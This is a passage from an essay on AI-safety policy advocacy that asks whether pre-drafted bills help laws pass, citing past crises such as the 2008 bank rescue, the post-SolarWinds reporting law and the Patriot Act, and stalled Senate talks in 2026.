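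Biden's executive order prompted a similar argument. One commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* thought the order had turned Republicans against AI safety for good. Green-Lowe called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, but found that Republican staffers in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. He seems to have been right about them, since Republicans were leading work on frontier safety bills in both chambers by 2026.

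### How prepared texts become law

In crises outside AI, lawmakers have often used proposals that were already written. gabsherm gives the example of the 2008 bank rescue, which grew out of a three-page proposal the Treasury Department had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, drawing on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Surveillance proposals that had lacked support went into the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

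In these cases a text was ready and a law followed, but gabsherm did not collect the drafts that nobody used. gabsherm acknowledges that all three texts also came through relationships inside the government. Carter is a better model for an outside group, but he presented his findings to two senators whose staff were already working on a similar scheme, which is far more access than a nonprofit gets by posting a bill on its website.

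In the fall of 2026 the Senate had several drafts to choose from, a serious incident to respond to, and negotiators from both parties. The talks still stalled, over a subject on which both sides had text. This is the best evidence so far that politics can stop a well-prepared proposal. But by December 2026 only five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Congress passed the cyberattack reporting law in 2022, more than a year after the SolarWinds hack became public.
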